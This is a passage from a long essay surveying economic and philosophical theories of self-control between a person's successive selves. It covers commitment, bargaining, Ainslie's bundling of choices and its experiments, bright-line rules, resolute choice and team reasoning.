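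Under the conditional plan, later selves punish a lapse by giving up, so the plan is not timeless cooperation. A self could have another reason to do the task if it took its own choice as evidence of what later selves would choose.

### How many selves it takes

Economists who study self-control often judge a policy by the preferences of the earliest self. Critics object that this binds later selves to the preferences of a self that no longer exists. In *Commitment and Welfare*, Caliendo and Findley (2014) tried to answer part of this objection by asking when committing to the earliest self's plan would leave every self better off than having no commitment.

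In their main example, a tree bears one piece of fruit a day. The self in charge can eat it unripe, for a benefit of *x*, or leave it to be eaten ripe the next day, for a larger benefit of *y*. Each self gives weight β to all future days. If β is below *x*/*y*, every self eats the fruit unripe, although a planner at the start would have wanted all of it to ripen. Caliendo and Findley prove that every self prefers the planner's scheme to this default if and only if the number of selves, *T*, satisfies

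*T* > 2 + (*x* − β*y*)/(β(*y* − *x*)).

These are the smallest numbers of selves that meet the condition:

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ripe fruit is worth twice as much** | 3 | 11 |
| **Ripe fruit is worth a third more** | 6 | 29 |

The task has the same structure. Putting *x* = 6, *y* = 8 and β = 1/2 into the formula gives *T* > 4, so the tree needs five selves. The last self gets no new fruit and can only eat what its predecessor left, so four selves have a choice to make, as in the task.

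Only the first self to eat might refuse the planner's scheme. It would most like to eat today's fruit unripe and have every later self wait. The planner's scheme differs from this ideal only on the first two days, however long the tree lives, while the default differs from it on every day after the first. Each further day adds β(*y* − *x*) to what the first self loses under the default, so with enough days it would rather wait along with everyone else.

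With only two selves, the scheme never benefits both, because the first already gets its favourite outcome by default. Caliendo and Findley also study a cake that the selves divide over time. For β between 0.2 and 0.8, the minimum number of selves needed for the scheme to benefit them all is between four and nine, depending on β and on how much the selves value past consumption. If each self cares only about its own consumption, no number is enough, because any change from the default that helps one self hurts another.

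These results compare two outcomes and do not show which plan the selves would choose if they could all meet. With five selves facing the task, self 1 gains 2 and self 2 gains 9 if everyone does it. If self 1 skips it and the plan starts a day later, they gain 4 and 1. Both plans beat the default for every self, but self 1 prefers the later start and self 2 prefers the earlier one. Caliendo and Findley accept that they can't predict the outcome of such a negotiation, and claim only that all the selves would choose the commitment plan over the default.

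### Payment runs one way

An earlier self can pay a later one by saving, and it has to pay before the later self does its part. In Laibson's model, today's self would leave tomorrow's self more money in return for a promise to be thrifty, but tomorrow's self can take the money and break the promise.

Earlier selves can sometimes influence later ones. Diamond and Koszegi describe a person who must work in the first of three periods, may work or retire in the second, and must retire in the third. The first self may want the second to work when the second would rather retire. The first self can sometimes make the second keep working by saving less, so that the second can't afford to retire. This isn't a trade, because the second self didn't agree to it and would have liked the money.

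Commitment devices work in the same one-sided way. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson studies assets that a person can sell only after a delay. A house, for example, is hard to turn into cash quickly, so it protects savings from the next self. Private devices can fail if that self can borrow. In his 1996 paper, Laibson imagines a person who gives all their assets to one bank in return for a stream of payments. A later self can use those payments as collateral for a loan from another bank and spend the money at once.

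When a deal mainly benefits later selves, they have gains to share but no direct way to send them back to earlier selves. If a single task takes 6 from self 1 and gives 8 to self 2, self 1 loses 2 by its own standard, because it gives half weight to self 2's gains and losses. A transfer of 5 from self 2 would be worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 to self 1, leaving self 1 ahead by 0.5 and self 2 by 3. Any transfer between 4 and 8 would leave both better off.

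If we ignore interest, a loan that self 1 spends and self 2 repays would transfer the 5 from self 2 to self 1. But self 1 takes out the loan and can spend the money without doing the task, so the loan works as a payment only if someone makes it conditional on the task. Easy credit could even leave the selves worse off overall by undoing the commitments that protected savings, a possibility that *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* raises about financial innovation in general.

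### Whitman's private bargains

Whitman is more hopeful. He replies to economists who treat overeating or smoking as a harm that the present self does to the future self, and who propose to tax it as governments tax pollution. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and its neighbours may reach an efficient arrangement themselves if bargaining is easy. Coase also held that such harms are reciprocal. Stopping a factory's smoke helps the neighbours but hurts the factory, and protecting the future self from a cake likewise hurts the self who wanted to eat it. Inconsistency also doesn't show which self should win, since always taking the earlier $100 would be as consistent as always waiting for the $110.

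In Whitman's example, eating a Twinkie is worth $5 to the present self and does $4 of harm to the future self. The future self would pay at most $4 to prevent it, so the present self eats the Twinkie, which is the efficient result. A tax of $1.50 reduces the present self's benefit to $3.50. The future self can now pay the present self, say, $3.75 to abstain, so the Twinkie goes uneaten even though its benefit before tax exceeds its harm. If the harm had been $6, the selves would have agreed not to eat the Twinkie even without a tax.

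Whitman describes three kinds of bargain. Selves who care somewhat about one another can agree that each will hold back if the others do, as in the conditional plan for the task. They can divide control, for instance by setting aside a fixed sum for gambling, which limits losses but allows carefree play. Or they can exchange one good for another. If the future self has more say over money and the present self more say over food, the future self can offer the present self a new CD in return for not eating fried chicken.

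This last bargain is possible because the two selves are present at the same time. Whitman says that in such cases the "future self" means a person's concern for distant benefits, which shares control of the body with the desire for immediate ones. If the selves are stages that hold control one after another, as in Laibson's model, the present self can both buy the CD and eat the chicken, because no other self is there to withhold the reward.

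As evidence for exchange between selves, Whitman cites Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson's finding that people are more likely to choose a luxury as a reward when they have worked harder for it. He also cites studies in which people put in more effort when they set themselves rewards. These findings show that people use rewards to manage their own behaviour, but a single agent who found rewards motivating would do the same.

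Whitman acknowledges that private bargains between selves can fail. Courts will rarely enforce them, so the selves must rely on repeated dealings and a reputation for keeping their word. He expects such arrangements to weaken as the dealings near their end, much as the plan for the task collapses when everyone can foresee the last day.

### Rasmusen's test of compensation

Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, models a person as successive selves who "never meet". Self 1 gains 1 from smoking and self 2 loses α, which is more than 1. When the person cannot borrow and prefers to consume income as it arrives, a market between the selves would let self 2 compensate self 1 for not smoking if α is greater than 1 + *r*, where *r* is the interest rate. A government could act as the missing market by banning smoking, taxing the later self and subsidising the earlier one.

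Rasmusen imagines a future self who would pay $20,000 to prevent a vice that the earlier self values at $5,000. Banning the vice is an improvement under the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. It is a Pareto improvement only if the future self actually compensates the earlier self, who would otherwise be worse off.

Rasmusen's selves can have something to trade even if they discount exponentially. Suppose that β = 1 and δ = 0.7 in the single task. Self 1 skips it, because −6 + 5.6 = −0.4, and any earlier self would agree. But if self 2 gives no weight to the past, it would pay 2 to have the task done. Self 1 would then be ahead by 2 − 1.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, and self 2 by 6. Strotz's consistent selves had no such disagreement because he also applied the discount function to the past. Self 2 would then value yesterday's cost at 6/0.7, or about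 8.6, and agree that skipping was right.

The compensation can fail in two ways. If the earliest self can borrow without limit and is impatient enough to consume everything, later selves have nothing to pay with. If self 1 instead cares enough about self 2 to be saving for it already, there is no deal because self 1 would rather self 2 kept the payment. With exponential discounting, this removes the argument for a ban. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a still earlier self might pay self 1 not to smoke, but only for a narrow range of harms.

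Rasmusen suggests avoiding the second problem by asking what payment self 1 would accept from an anonymous outsider. This measures each self's gain or loss more cleanly, but a payment from an outsider is not a trade between the selves.

Whitman and Rasmusen therefore disagree more about who the parties are than about bargaining. Whitman's bargains require either two interests that are active at the same time or a series of selves with no known end. Rasmusen's requires a third party to transfer the money, and its result depends on which self has control at the start. If self 2 somehow held the right to decide whether self 1 smoked, the default would be no smoking. Self 1 would have to buy permission, and no sale would occur because smoking is worth less to self 1 than it costs self 2.

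## Treating one choice as evidence of later choices

The selves facing the daily task would all have gained if every one of them had done it, but none could pay another or hold it to a promise. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has studied impulsiveness since the 1970s, thinks people often solve this problem without payment or enforcement, by treating what they do today as a sign of what they will do on every similar occasion. He calls this *recursive self-prediction* in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012).

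Ainslie's account starts with a person who repeatedly meets the same kind of temptation and cannot be sure how they will behave next time. Their best clue is how they are behaving now. If they give in, they expect to give in later too and lose the rewards of holding out, whereas if they resist, they can look forward to those rewards. Ainslie calls this prediction recursive because it becomes part of what today's choice is worth, and so helps determine the choice it was based on.

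### The arithmetic of a series

Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically, with value = amount/(1 + delay in days). Offered 6 now or 10 tomorrow, they take the 6, because tomorrow's 10 is worth only 5. Now suppose they will face the same choice every three days, four times in all, and today's choice stands for all four. These are the values as they look today:

| Day of choice | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
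|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| **Total** | **8.96** | **9.16** |

The larger rewards have a slightly higher total value. With only three choices, their total would have been lower, at 8.25 against 8.36. The smaller reward is worth more only in the immediate choice, and in each later pair the larger reward is worth slightly more.

Exponential discounting gives no such reversal. A daily discount factor of one half also makes tomorrow's 10 worth 5 today, but it keeps the ratio between the two rewards at 6 to 5 for every later choice. The totals for four choices are 6.86 and 5.71, and lengthening the series would multiply both by the same factor. Someone who discounts this way takes the 6 today and is content to do the same every time.

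Quasi-hyperbolic discounting can also produce the reversal. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, today's choice is again 6 against 5, but each later one is 3 against 5, so waiting is worth more over two choices, 10 against 9. Ainslie accepts that this can happen when δ is close to 1. He objects that people have to learn such patience about the distant future, and he wants to explain how they learn it. When people discount steeply, hyperbolic and exponential curves give very different totals. He compares four rewards of 10 at delays of 10, 20, 30 and 40 periods, using curves that both value the nearest reward at 1. The hyperbolic total is 2.15 and the exponential total is 1.11. With ten rewards, the hyperbolic total rises to 3.08 and the exponential total is still 1.11.

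### "Just this once"

The totals don't include the most tempting plan, which is to take the 6 today and wait on the other three occasions. Valued today, that plan is worth 10.16, more than either of the others. Bundling works only if the person doesn't believe they would carry it out.

Ainslie thinks that a recovering alcoholic refuses a drink because it would damage her belief that she will stay sober, not because she fears that a later self will take revenge. Without that belief, she has little reason not to get drunk. In *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (2009), he applies the same reasoning to a dieter with a piece of chocolate. The chocolate adds no detectable weight, but by eating it the dieter loses the expectation of keeping to the diet.

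The person can still look for a reason why today does not count. The alcoholic may decide that New Year's Eve is an exception, then her birthday, and then Saturdays. Ainslie argues that such exceptions are harder to justify when there is an obvious line, such as the one between some drinking and none. Eating has no such line, because nobody can give it up and one diet looks much like another. He cites findings that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while about 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep weight off in the long term. The contrast fits his account, though smoking and overeating differ in many other ways.

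A known last occasion is a more serious threat. In the series above, the self who chooses on day 3 has only three choices left and prefers the smaller rewards, even if it believes its choice settles the rest. Waiting today is therefore no longer a sign of waiting later, and the plan unravels as the daily task did. Four choices are enough only if a single decision fixes them all; otherwise, each self must have at least three more choices ahead of it.

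When no last occasion is in view, the selves do have something to trade. Each gives up 1 by its own standard when it waits, and gains when later selves wait. Unlike in an ordinary trade, no two selves swap anything. A self that waits on day 3 benefits the self of day 0, and gains in turn when the selves of days 6, 9 and so on wait.

### Experiments on bundled choices

In 2001 the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the idea on students. As Ainslie describes the experiment, they used an auction to find the smallest immediate sum that each student preferred to a larger, later one. They then offered five such choices, spaced days apart. One group expected to choose afresh each time. Another made a single choice that applied to all five. A third group expected to choose each time, but were told that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every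 time. The proportion of students who took the larger, later rewards was much higher in the second group than in the first, and the third group fell in between. The pattern was the same when the rewards were slices of pizza instead of money.

In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) ran a version with eight rats and sugar water. Each press of a lever delivered the chosen reward once in one condition and three times in a row in the other. When the two rewards were close to equally attractive, the rats chose the larger, later one more often if it came in threes. The result suggests that adding up a series of rewards can favor the larger, later ones without any capacity for self-reflection. But the rats whose single press determined three deliveries had no later choice to predict, and neither did the students who chose once for all five weeks. Those conditions tested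 whether delayed rewards add up. Only the third group of students tested whether people can link a series of choices by thinking of today's choice as a precedent.

That part of the evidence is weak. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, point out that Kirby and Guastello never collected the later choices, so nobody knows whether students who waited the first time would have kept waiting. Kirby and Guastello had also told the third group their hypothesis as if it were a fact, and those students may have answered to please them. A 2010 experiment by Andre Hofmeyr, Ainslie and others collected four choices, two weeks apart. The same suggestion made smokers more patient, but not non-smokers. The 2018 paper also criticizes this experiment because it based each student's options on their earlier answers, which can reward people for answering strategically.

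Ainslie and colleagues then ran their own experiment on 230 students in Atlanta. Each student made 70 decisions between a sum of $10 to $300 and a larger sum 28 days later. Some saw one pair of payments at a time, and others saw two or three pairs together, starting 35 days apart. Some of those who saw several pairs could choose differently in each, while others had to choose the same way in all. The researchers estimated that exponential discounting fitted 29.5 per cent of the choices better than hyperbolic discounting did when pairs were shown singly, and 73.7 per cent when they were shown together.

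This is a large effect on consistency, but bundling did not lower the estimated discount rates, which rose by a statistically insignificant amount. Even the students who were free to choose differently in each pair made all their choices in one sitting, so no later self had the chance to depart from an earlier self's choice.

*Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) addressed a different worry, that bundling rewards might make people more patient only because a bundle is a larger sum, and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. The study therefore kept the totals fixed, at $500 now or $1,000 later, and split them into one, three or nine instalments. Again, one choice fixed the whole series. The 252 participants, who were choosing between hypothetical payments, would wait longer for the larger total the more instalments it came in. The size of the effect was close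 to what adding up the hyperbolically discounted values of the instalments predicts.

*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, covered four bundling experiments and counted three as successes. But Khan and Dhar found the opposite effect in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, which offered people a choice between a vice (something immediately appealing) and a virtue (something better in the long run). More people chose the vice when they saw the decision as one of a series of similar future choices than when they saw it alone. We would expect this from people who believe in the plan worth 10.16, since a lapse today seems to matter less if there will be other chances to be good. Reminding people of the series helps only if they also think that today's choice is evidence of how they will choose later.

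### Evidence or cause

In *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018), the philosopher Arif Ahmed considers whether people have a reason to resist a temptation now if doing so is evidence that they will resist it later. Richard Pettigrew sets out the argument in a review of *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, the collection in which it appeared. In the example, a worker on a coffee break has watched one episode of a television programme and wants to watch another. The same temptation will return at every break for years, and the worker would like to give in now and resist on all later occasions. Ahmed doubts that resisting now would do much to bring about later resistance, but he thinks it would be evidence of it. CDT therefore recommends watching the second episode, while EDT may well recommend stopping.

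Pettigrew notes that someone already convinced of EDT can use this argument to conclude that resisting temptation is rational, while someone convinced that reason requires us to resist temptation can take the case as support for EDT.

In the example with 6 and 10, today's self loses 1 by waiting and would gain a total of 1.20 from the three later waits. EDT therefore recommends waiting if waiting today raises the probability of each later wait by more than 83 percentage points. In a series of ten choices, the threshold falls to 44 points. The total later gain grows without limit as the series gets longer, so even a weak connection would be enough in a long enough series.

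However, the series may have to be very long. Suppose a person treats their past choices as a sample of their habits. If they have waited *w* times out of *n*, they put the chance of waiting next time at (*w* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a standard rule for estimating an unknown frequency. With no earlier choices, the estimate would be two thirds if they waited today and one third if they gave in. That difference of 33 points is enough if the series has 18 choices. After ten earlier choices, the difference is only 1/13, or about 8 points, and the series would need more than 30,000 choices. At one choice every three days, that would take about 270 years.

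So learning about oneself in this ordinary way gives little reason to resist temptation if one already has a long record of past choices. A long-standing smoker learns almost nothing new from smoking one more cigarette. Ainslie's mechanism works only if a single lapse counts for far more than one observation among many. It could if the person has been relying on a rule without exceptions, or thinks of themselves as someone who never gets drunk.

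A lapse could also cause later ones, because the person will remember it, may lose faith in the rule, and will then have less reason to keep it. Ainslie and colleagues describe the link this way, giving the example of a jogger who gets up in the rain because she believes that today's decision has some causal influence on later ones. A CDT agent who believed this could get up too. Ahmed's case for EDT depends on the causal influence being weak, so he and Ainslie disagree partly about psychology.

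Ainslie's favourite thought experiment shows that some connection between a smoker's present choice and her later ones matters to her, but it does not show whether that connection is influence or evidence. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does tonight. She then has no reason to refuse tonight's cigarette. She also has no reason to refuse it if the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does tonight. Ainslie infers that the cigarette matters as a precedent, and not through any physical effect on later choices. But because the angel has fixed her future, tonight's choice can neither influence later ones nor be evidence about them.

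Ainslie also cites Newcomb's problem to support the same conclusion. The cigarette would correspond to the visible thousand dollars, and a future without smoking to the million. But tonight's choice can affect tomorrow's through memory, whereas the choice in Newcomb's problem cannot affect what is in the box. The parallel is exact only if the smoker will forget what she did. Under EDT, it could then still be rational for her to refuse, because her choice would be evidence of what sort of person she is. Under CDT, she should smoke. A defender of CDT would add that refusing a cigarette to get good news about her willpower would not increase it.

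Under FDT, it matters why tonight's choice and next week's match. They may match because the same strong craving causes both. The craving is then like the lesion in the smoking case, and an FDT agent ignores the correlation. Or they may match because the smoker will go through the same reasoning next week and reach the same answer, as a copy would. An FDT agent takes that connection into account, and resisting because of it would be timeless cooperation. Resisting to protect a later self's confidence would not be, because that effect depends on memory passing information from one self to the next.

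### Dong's bright lines

The causal version has the more developed theory. *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong, 2025) tries to explain why a small lapse so often leads to a full relapse. In the model, a consumer chooses each day how much of an addictive good to use. Past use builds up a stock *s* that fades over time, so tomorrow's stock is ρ*s* + *a*, where *a* is today's use and ρ is between 0 and 1. A larger stock makes the consumer worse off and further use more appealing. The consumer has beta-delta preferences, knows it, and lives forever, so there is no last self from which cooperation could unravel.

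In the equilibria that Dong studies, each self's choice depends only on the stock it inherits. In some of these equilibria, one level of the stock is a *bright line*. A consumer who starts at or below the line never goes above it, while one who goes even slightly above it ends up at a much higher level and stays there.

Dong calls consumption excessive if it settles above the level that a consistent consumer would choose with the discount factor δ̂, where

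δ̂/(1 − δ̂) = βδ/(1 − δ).

This imaginary consumer gives the future as a whole the same weight as the real consumer does, but discounts each period by the same factor, δ̂. If β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, for example, δ̂ is about 0.82. Dong proves that if δ is high enough, every equilibrium without a bright line leads to excessive consumption. In an equilibrium with a bright line, a consumer who starts below the line avoids excessive consumption.

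Restraint today has no lasting benefit without a line, because later selves will return to heavy use anyway. A line makes their use depend on what today's self does. They reward restraint by keeping their use low and punish a lapse by using heavily from then on. They carry out the punishment because, once the stock is over the line, each of them prefers heavy use, given what it expects the others to do.

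Dong's second theorem is that, if past use feeds craving strongly enough, each equilibrium without a bright line is Pareto-dominated by one with a line, at least for starting stocks near or above it. Every self does at least as well in the new equilibrium, and some do better. The proof builds the new equilibrium from the old one by leaving behaviour above the line unchanged and having the selves at or below the line stay there. A self at the line could still do what the old equilibrium prescribed and get the old payoff, so it can't be worse off by choosing not to, and its successors are better off. This is a gain from trade, with the old equilibrium as the default.

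The model also gives a reason for total abstinence. Dong shows that a consumer at a line above zero will cross it after any unexpected surge of craving, however small, because the self at such a line is exactly indifferent between staying and bingeing. If it strictly preferred to stay, a self slightly over the line would prefer to come back, and the threat of relapse would not be credible. When the line is at zero, later selves cannot undo a first use, so the threat is credible even if the self strictly prefers to abstain. A small surge then does not lead to use. This is a second explanation for the contrast between drinkers and dieters, in addition to the difficulty of saying where a diet's line is.

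Bright lines can also do harm. When δ is high compared with the bias towards the present, there are equilibria in which the consumer uses less than would be good for them because they fear what would follow if they crossed the line. Dong gives anorexia as an example, following Ainslie's point that rules can turn into compulsions.

The selves could still forgive a lapse by agreeing on a new, slightly higher line. Dong argues that the equilibria resist renegotiation, but only in a weak sense based on comparing the futures available within a single equilibrium. This does not rule out moving to another equilibrium, as the alcoholic proposes to do on New Year's Eve.

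### Distrust that confirms itself

The same reasoning that supports resisting can support giving in. A person who is sure they will take the smaller reward on every later occasion, whatever they do today, compares 6 with 5 and takes the 6. The next self has one more lapse as evidence that later selves will give in, and does the same. Dean was in this situation when he stayed up late because he did not trust tomorrow's self to work.

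Both patterns are also stable in Dong's model. The equilibrium without a line exists even when every self would prefer one with a line. When the line is at abstinence, Dong expects the consumer to adopt the better equilibrium because all the selves agree that it is better. But they can agree on this without any of them knowing that the others have adopted it. If the consumer has already used heavily, the model leads to excessive use in any case.

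EDT doesn't guarantee an escape either. A person with a long history of giving in will learn little from resisting once, as the estimate of 1/13 shows, and may reasonably attribute it to luck. Ainslie accepts that his theory allows more than one outcome. He argues that people's choices can't be predicted from their incentives alone, because a small change in how people interpret what they are doing can change what they choose. He may well be right, but this makes the theory hard to test. The theory also leaves open how a person gets from distrust to trust, and this gap is part of the appeal of theories on which the selves reason as a team.

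### Do people reverse their choices?

All of this assumes that people would otherwise switch to the smaller reward as it came near. Ainslie cites many experiments in which they seem to. But studies that use questions like the earlier one about $100 and $110 don't follow the same people over time to see whether they switch as the dates approach.

Longitudinal tests have given the theory of hyperbolic discounting less support. Read and colleagues, in *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012), tested the prediction that people who discount hyperbolically will revise their plans to bring consumption forward, and found few such reversals. Harrison and Lau, in *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?*, suggest one reason why other experiments might mislead. People may doubt that an experimenter will really pay them in a month, so taking money today is sensible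 for reasons unrelated to how they discount.

The Atlanta experiment used the same payment method for every date to reduce this problem. Among students who saw one pair of payments at a time, the estimate of β was 0.97. With a bias that small, a person reverses a choice only if the two rewards were initially within about 3 per cent of each other in value. Choices varied a good deal around this average, since about half of all those in the experiment fitted hyperbolic discounting better than exponential. The choices were also about money, which people need not spend on the day they receive it, so the estimate may not apply to cigarettes.

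Ainslie can reply that people who show no reversals have already learned to bundle their choices. Ainslie and colleagues list this as one possible reading of the evidence, alongside the simpler one that many people discount money exponentially. Both readings fit a person whose choices are consistent, but they differ over what would happen if that person came to believe that today's choice had no bearing on any other. The old impatience should return if the person had been bundling, whereas an exponential discounter should choose as before.

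## Resolutions, bargains and teams of selves

Someone who stopped treating today's choice as evidence of later ones would lose one reason for restraint, but might still have made a resolution. Andreou explains in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that resolutions are puzzling because the commitment looks redundant if the person prefers the planned act when the time comes, and keeping it looks irrational if they prefer something else.

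Johanna Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, works through the case of the coffee break and the television programme. The worker can watch no episodes, one or two, and her ranking changes for a while once she has seen the first:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start of the break** | One | None | Two |
| **After one episode** | Two | One | None |
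| **After the break** | One | None | Two |

A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what her later selves will do and chooses the best option given that prediction. This worker expects that if she watches one episode she will watch another, so she watches none. Yet at all three times she would rather watch one than none. Since the selves rank the outcomes differently, stopping after one is a gain from trade over the default of watching none.

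### McClennen's resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that the worker could rationally watch one episode and stop. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan she likes best at the outset and then carries it out. McClennen defended resolute choice when each self, by its own preferences at the time, does at least as well under the plan as under sophisticated choice. A plan to watch one episode meets this condition, but a plan to watch two does not, because the first self would rather watch none.

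In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Adrian Piper gives a version with numbers. Irene wants to diet but expects to abandon it later. She could ask her dentist to wire her jaw shut.

| | Stick to the diet | Wire the jaw | Abandon the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Irene now** | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Irene later** | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Sticking to the diet is better than wiring her jaw, by 1 for Irene now and by 2 for Irene later. Piper suggests that the later Irene may stick to the diet out of gratitude and relief that her jaw was not wired.

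But by then her jaw is free, and she is choosing between 3 and 5. Sticking to the diet gives her 2 more than a wired jaw would have, but 2 less than breaking it now would. McClennen's argument works only if she measures her gain against a default that is no longer available. The worker is in the same position, since she can't choose to watch nothing once she has watched an episode.

UDT gives a reason to use the old default. Suppose the earlier Irene predicts accurately, and leaves her jaw free only if she foresees that she will keep the diet. The later Irene then gets 3 if her policy is to keep it, and a wired jaw and 1 if her policy is to break it. If she chooses policies by her own preferences, she keeps the diet. CDT and EDT both recommend breaking it, because she already knows that her jaw is free. Even under UDT, she has this reason only if the earlier decision depended on such a prediction,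 because she gains nothing by keeping the diet if the earlier Irene would have left her jaw free anyway.

Thoma considers whether McClennen could instead require a rational person to care about what is best across all her selves. She finds it implausible that pursuing one's ends effectively requires this, because people need not care about their past or future preferences. If the worker did care enough, she would already prefer to stop. Thoma therefore reads McClennen as proposing that selves cooperate as separate people do, each for its own benefit.

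### Gauthier and Hume's two farmers

The usual model for such cooperation is David Hume's story of two farmers, A and B. A's crop ripens first. If B helps harvest it, A can return the favour when B's crop ripens. Each farmer would most like to receive help without giving any, then to exchange help, then to harvest alone, and least of all to give help without receiving any. Once A's crop is in, A does better by not helping B. B foresees this and doesn't help A, so each harvests alone.

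David Gauthier argued in 1994 that people should judge ways of deliberating, rather than single acts, by how well they serve their preferences. On his account, someone who has given an assurance should honour it unless doing so would leave them worse off than if they had never given it. Farmer A should therefore help B, because exchanging help is better for A than harvesting alone. The worker who has resolved to stop after one episode should stop, because she still prefers one episode to none.

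Thoma's main objection is that A's ranking of the outcomes stays the same, while the worker's changes. A can therefore judge Gauthier's way of deliberating by a single standard, but after one episode the worker would prefer a way of deliberating that let her watch two.

In 1997 Gauthier tried a different argument for resisting temptation. Even while the worker wants a second episode today, she may prefer to watch only one on every future break. Gauthier called these her "vanishing point" preferences and thought she should act on them today as well. She would rather always stop than never stop, but she would like an exception for today even better, as Ainslie's alcoholic would on New Year's Eve. Gauthier's argument requires her to treat similar cases alike, and Thoma argues that she doesn't have to do that to pursue her ends effectively. Gauthier came to doubt that his account of assurances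 carried over to resolutions, because he thought that we regard other people as ends in themselves but not our own earlier selves.

In *Negotiating with myself*, an essay for the London School of Economics, Thoma grants that the farmers have reason to keep their agreement and asks whether a later self could have the same kind of reason. Her example is someone who resolves to work in the evenings during a conference in a beautiful city, but after arriving changes their mind about the value of prudence.

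If the earlier self counts as another person, the later self never agreed to the plan, since it did not exist when the earlier one made it. Thoma compares the later self to a farmer who wakes from a nap to find that a neighbour has harvested the field unasked. Returning the favour might be nice, but neither fairness nor self-interest requires it. If the two selves are instead one person, that person has changed their mind, and people may normally revise their plans when they do. Likewise, you have no reason to force your help on a neighbour who once wanted it but has come to despise you.

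The comparison with the nap is hard to answer without appealing to prediction, as UDT allows. The comparison with the neighbour fits less well. The neighbour who no longer wants help has released you from the debt, but after the break the worker will again wish she had stopped. One of her selves still wants the favour, though that self has done nothing to earn it.

### Holton and Bratman on intentions

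Other philosophers look for the reason in the nature of intentions, without supposing that one self owes anything to another. Gold (2021) examines several of these views in *Guard against temptation*, using the example of someone who has resolved to eat only one biscuit with her coffee.

Richard Holton thinks people make resolutions to overcome inclinations they expect to have later. He thinks it is rational not to reconsider a resolution when standing firm reflects reasonable habits. For example, someone who has resolved not to eat a second biscuit simply refuses when offered one.

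Gold objects that if she remembers her resolution, she can easily infer that she now probably thinks a second biscuit would be better. Holton agrees that once she reconsiders, it would be rational for her to change her mind. He can't easily treat the resolution itself as a reason for her to stop at that point, because people could then create reasons for doing anything just by intending to do it.

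Michael Bratman has an answer for someone who has already reopened the question. He thinks that a person's present outlook includes plans and policies for the future, and may include the aim of governing her own life over time. Taking a second biscuit would conflict with that aim, and she can foresee that she would regret it. Together, these thoughts can lead her to judge that stopping is better. This is a plausible account of how people persuade themselves to keep a resolution. But Bratman does not think that rationality requires anyone to have the aim, so the account gives a person who lacks it no reason to stop. And once a person's judgement has changed in this way, she is no longer keeping a plan that looks worse to her.

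### Gold's team reasoning

Gold's own answer draws on a theory of how people act in groups. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they differ. The players can't settle on "high" using standard game theory alone, because both choosing "low" is also an equilibrium. Caring about each other wouldn't help, since their payoffs are already the same. The problem disappears if they use what Gold and others call *team reasoning*, in which each player asks "What should we do?" and then does their part.

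A self can reason in the same way, treating the person over time as the team. It asks what the whole person should do and what its own part is, instead of asking "What should I-now do?"

An example that Gold, in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, takes from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin shows how this differs from resolute choice. Someone goes to the cinema every Saturday. The next four films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, but the person must miss one of them to write a report. Each week's self counts its own film double. These are the costs of writing the report in each week, as each self judges them:

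| Report written | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 | Self 4 | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Week 1** | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Week 2** | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Week 3** | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| **Week 4** | 13 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 13 |

A naive person puts the report off each week, believing they will write it the next, and misses the best film. Sophisticated selves do better. Self 3 would leave the report to week 4, so self 2 writes it in week 2. Self 1 foresees this and goes to the cinema.

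A self that identifies with the whole person writes the report in week 1, because that puts the least total burden on the person. This plan fails McClennen's test because it leaves self 1 worse off by 1 than sophisticated choice would. If the default were the naive outcome instead, all four selves would gain. So resolute choice requires every self to gain relative to the default, whereas team reasoning can require a self to accept a loss.

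Team reasoning can also help impartial selves. Andreou describes "impartially benevolent free riders", who care about everyone equally but still fail to contribute to a shared goal. Gold makes a similar point about goals that need a minimum number of contributions, such as passing an exam. If an impartial self expects the others not to study, its own evening of study seems pointless.

We can't reasonably expect every self to work out the best plan for the person. Gold suggests that an early self can do this and store the plan in memory as an intention. Later selves who identify with the person then need only recall their part, and remembering the plan may itself lead a self to identify with the person.

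The early self must allow for the chance that later selves won't do their part. Suppose passing an exam is worth 10 and takes two evenings of study, each with a value of −2. If the second self will do its part with probability ω, studying on the first evening has an expected value of 8ω − 2, so the first self should study only if ω is above one quarter. Gold uses this kind of calculation, which the economist Michael Bacharach introduced for groups, to explain how it can be rational to resolve to resist a temptation even though one may give in.

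Gold also replies to Thoma that a later self's preferences can replace an earlier self's without changing the preferences of the person as a whole. The later self can recognise the resolution as its own because it belongs to that person. Thoma could respond that if the person's underlying desires still favour one biscuit, stopping is rational because it is what she really wants, and cooperation isn't needed to explain it. Gold disagrees because she thinks there are two standards of rationality, and that a self that doesn't identify with the person can rationally eat the second biscuit.

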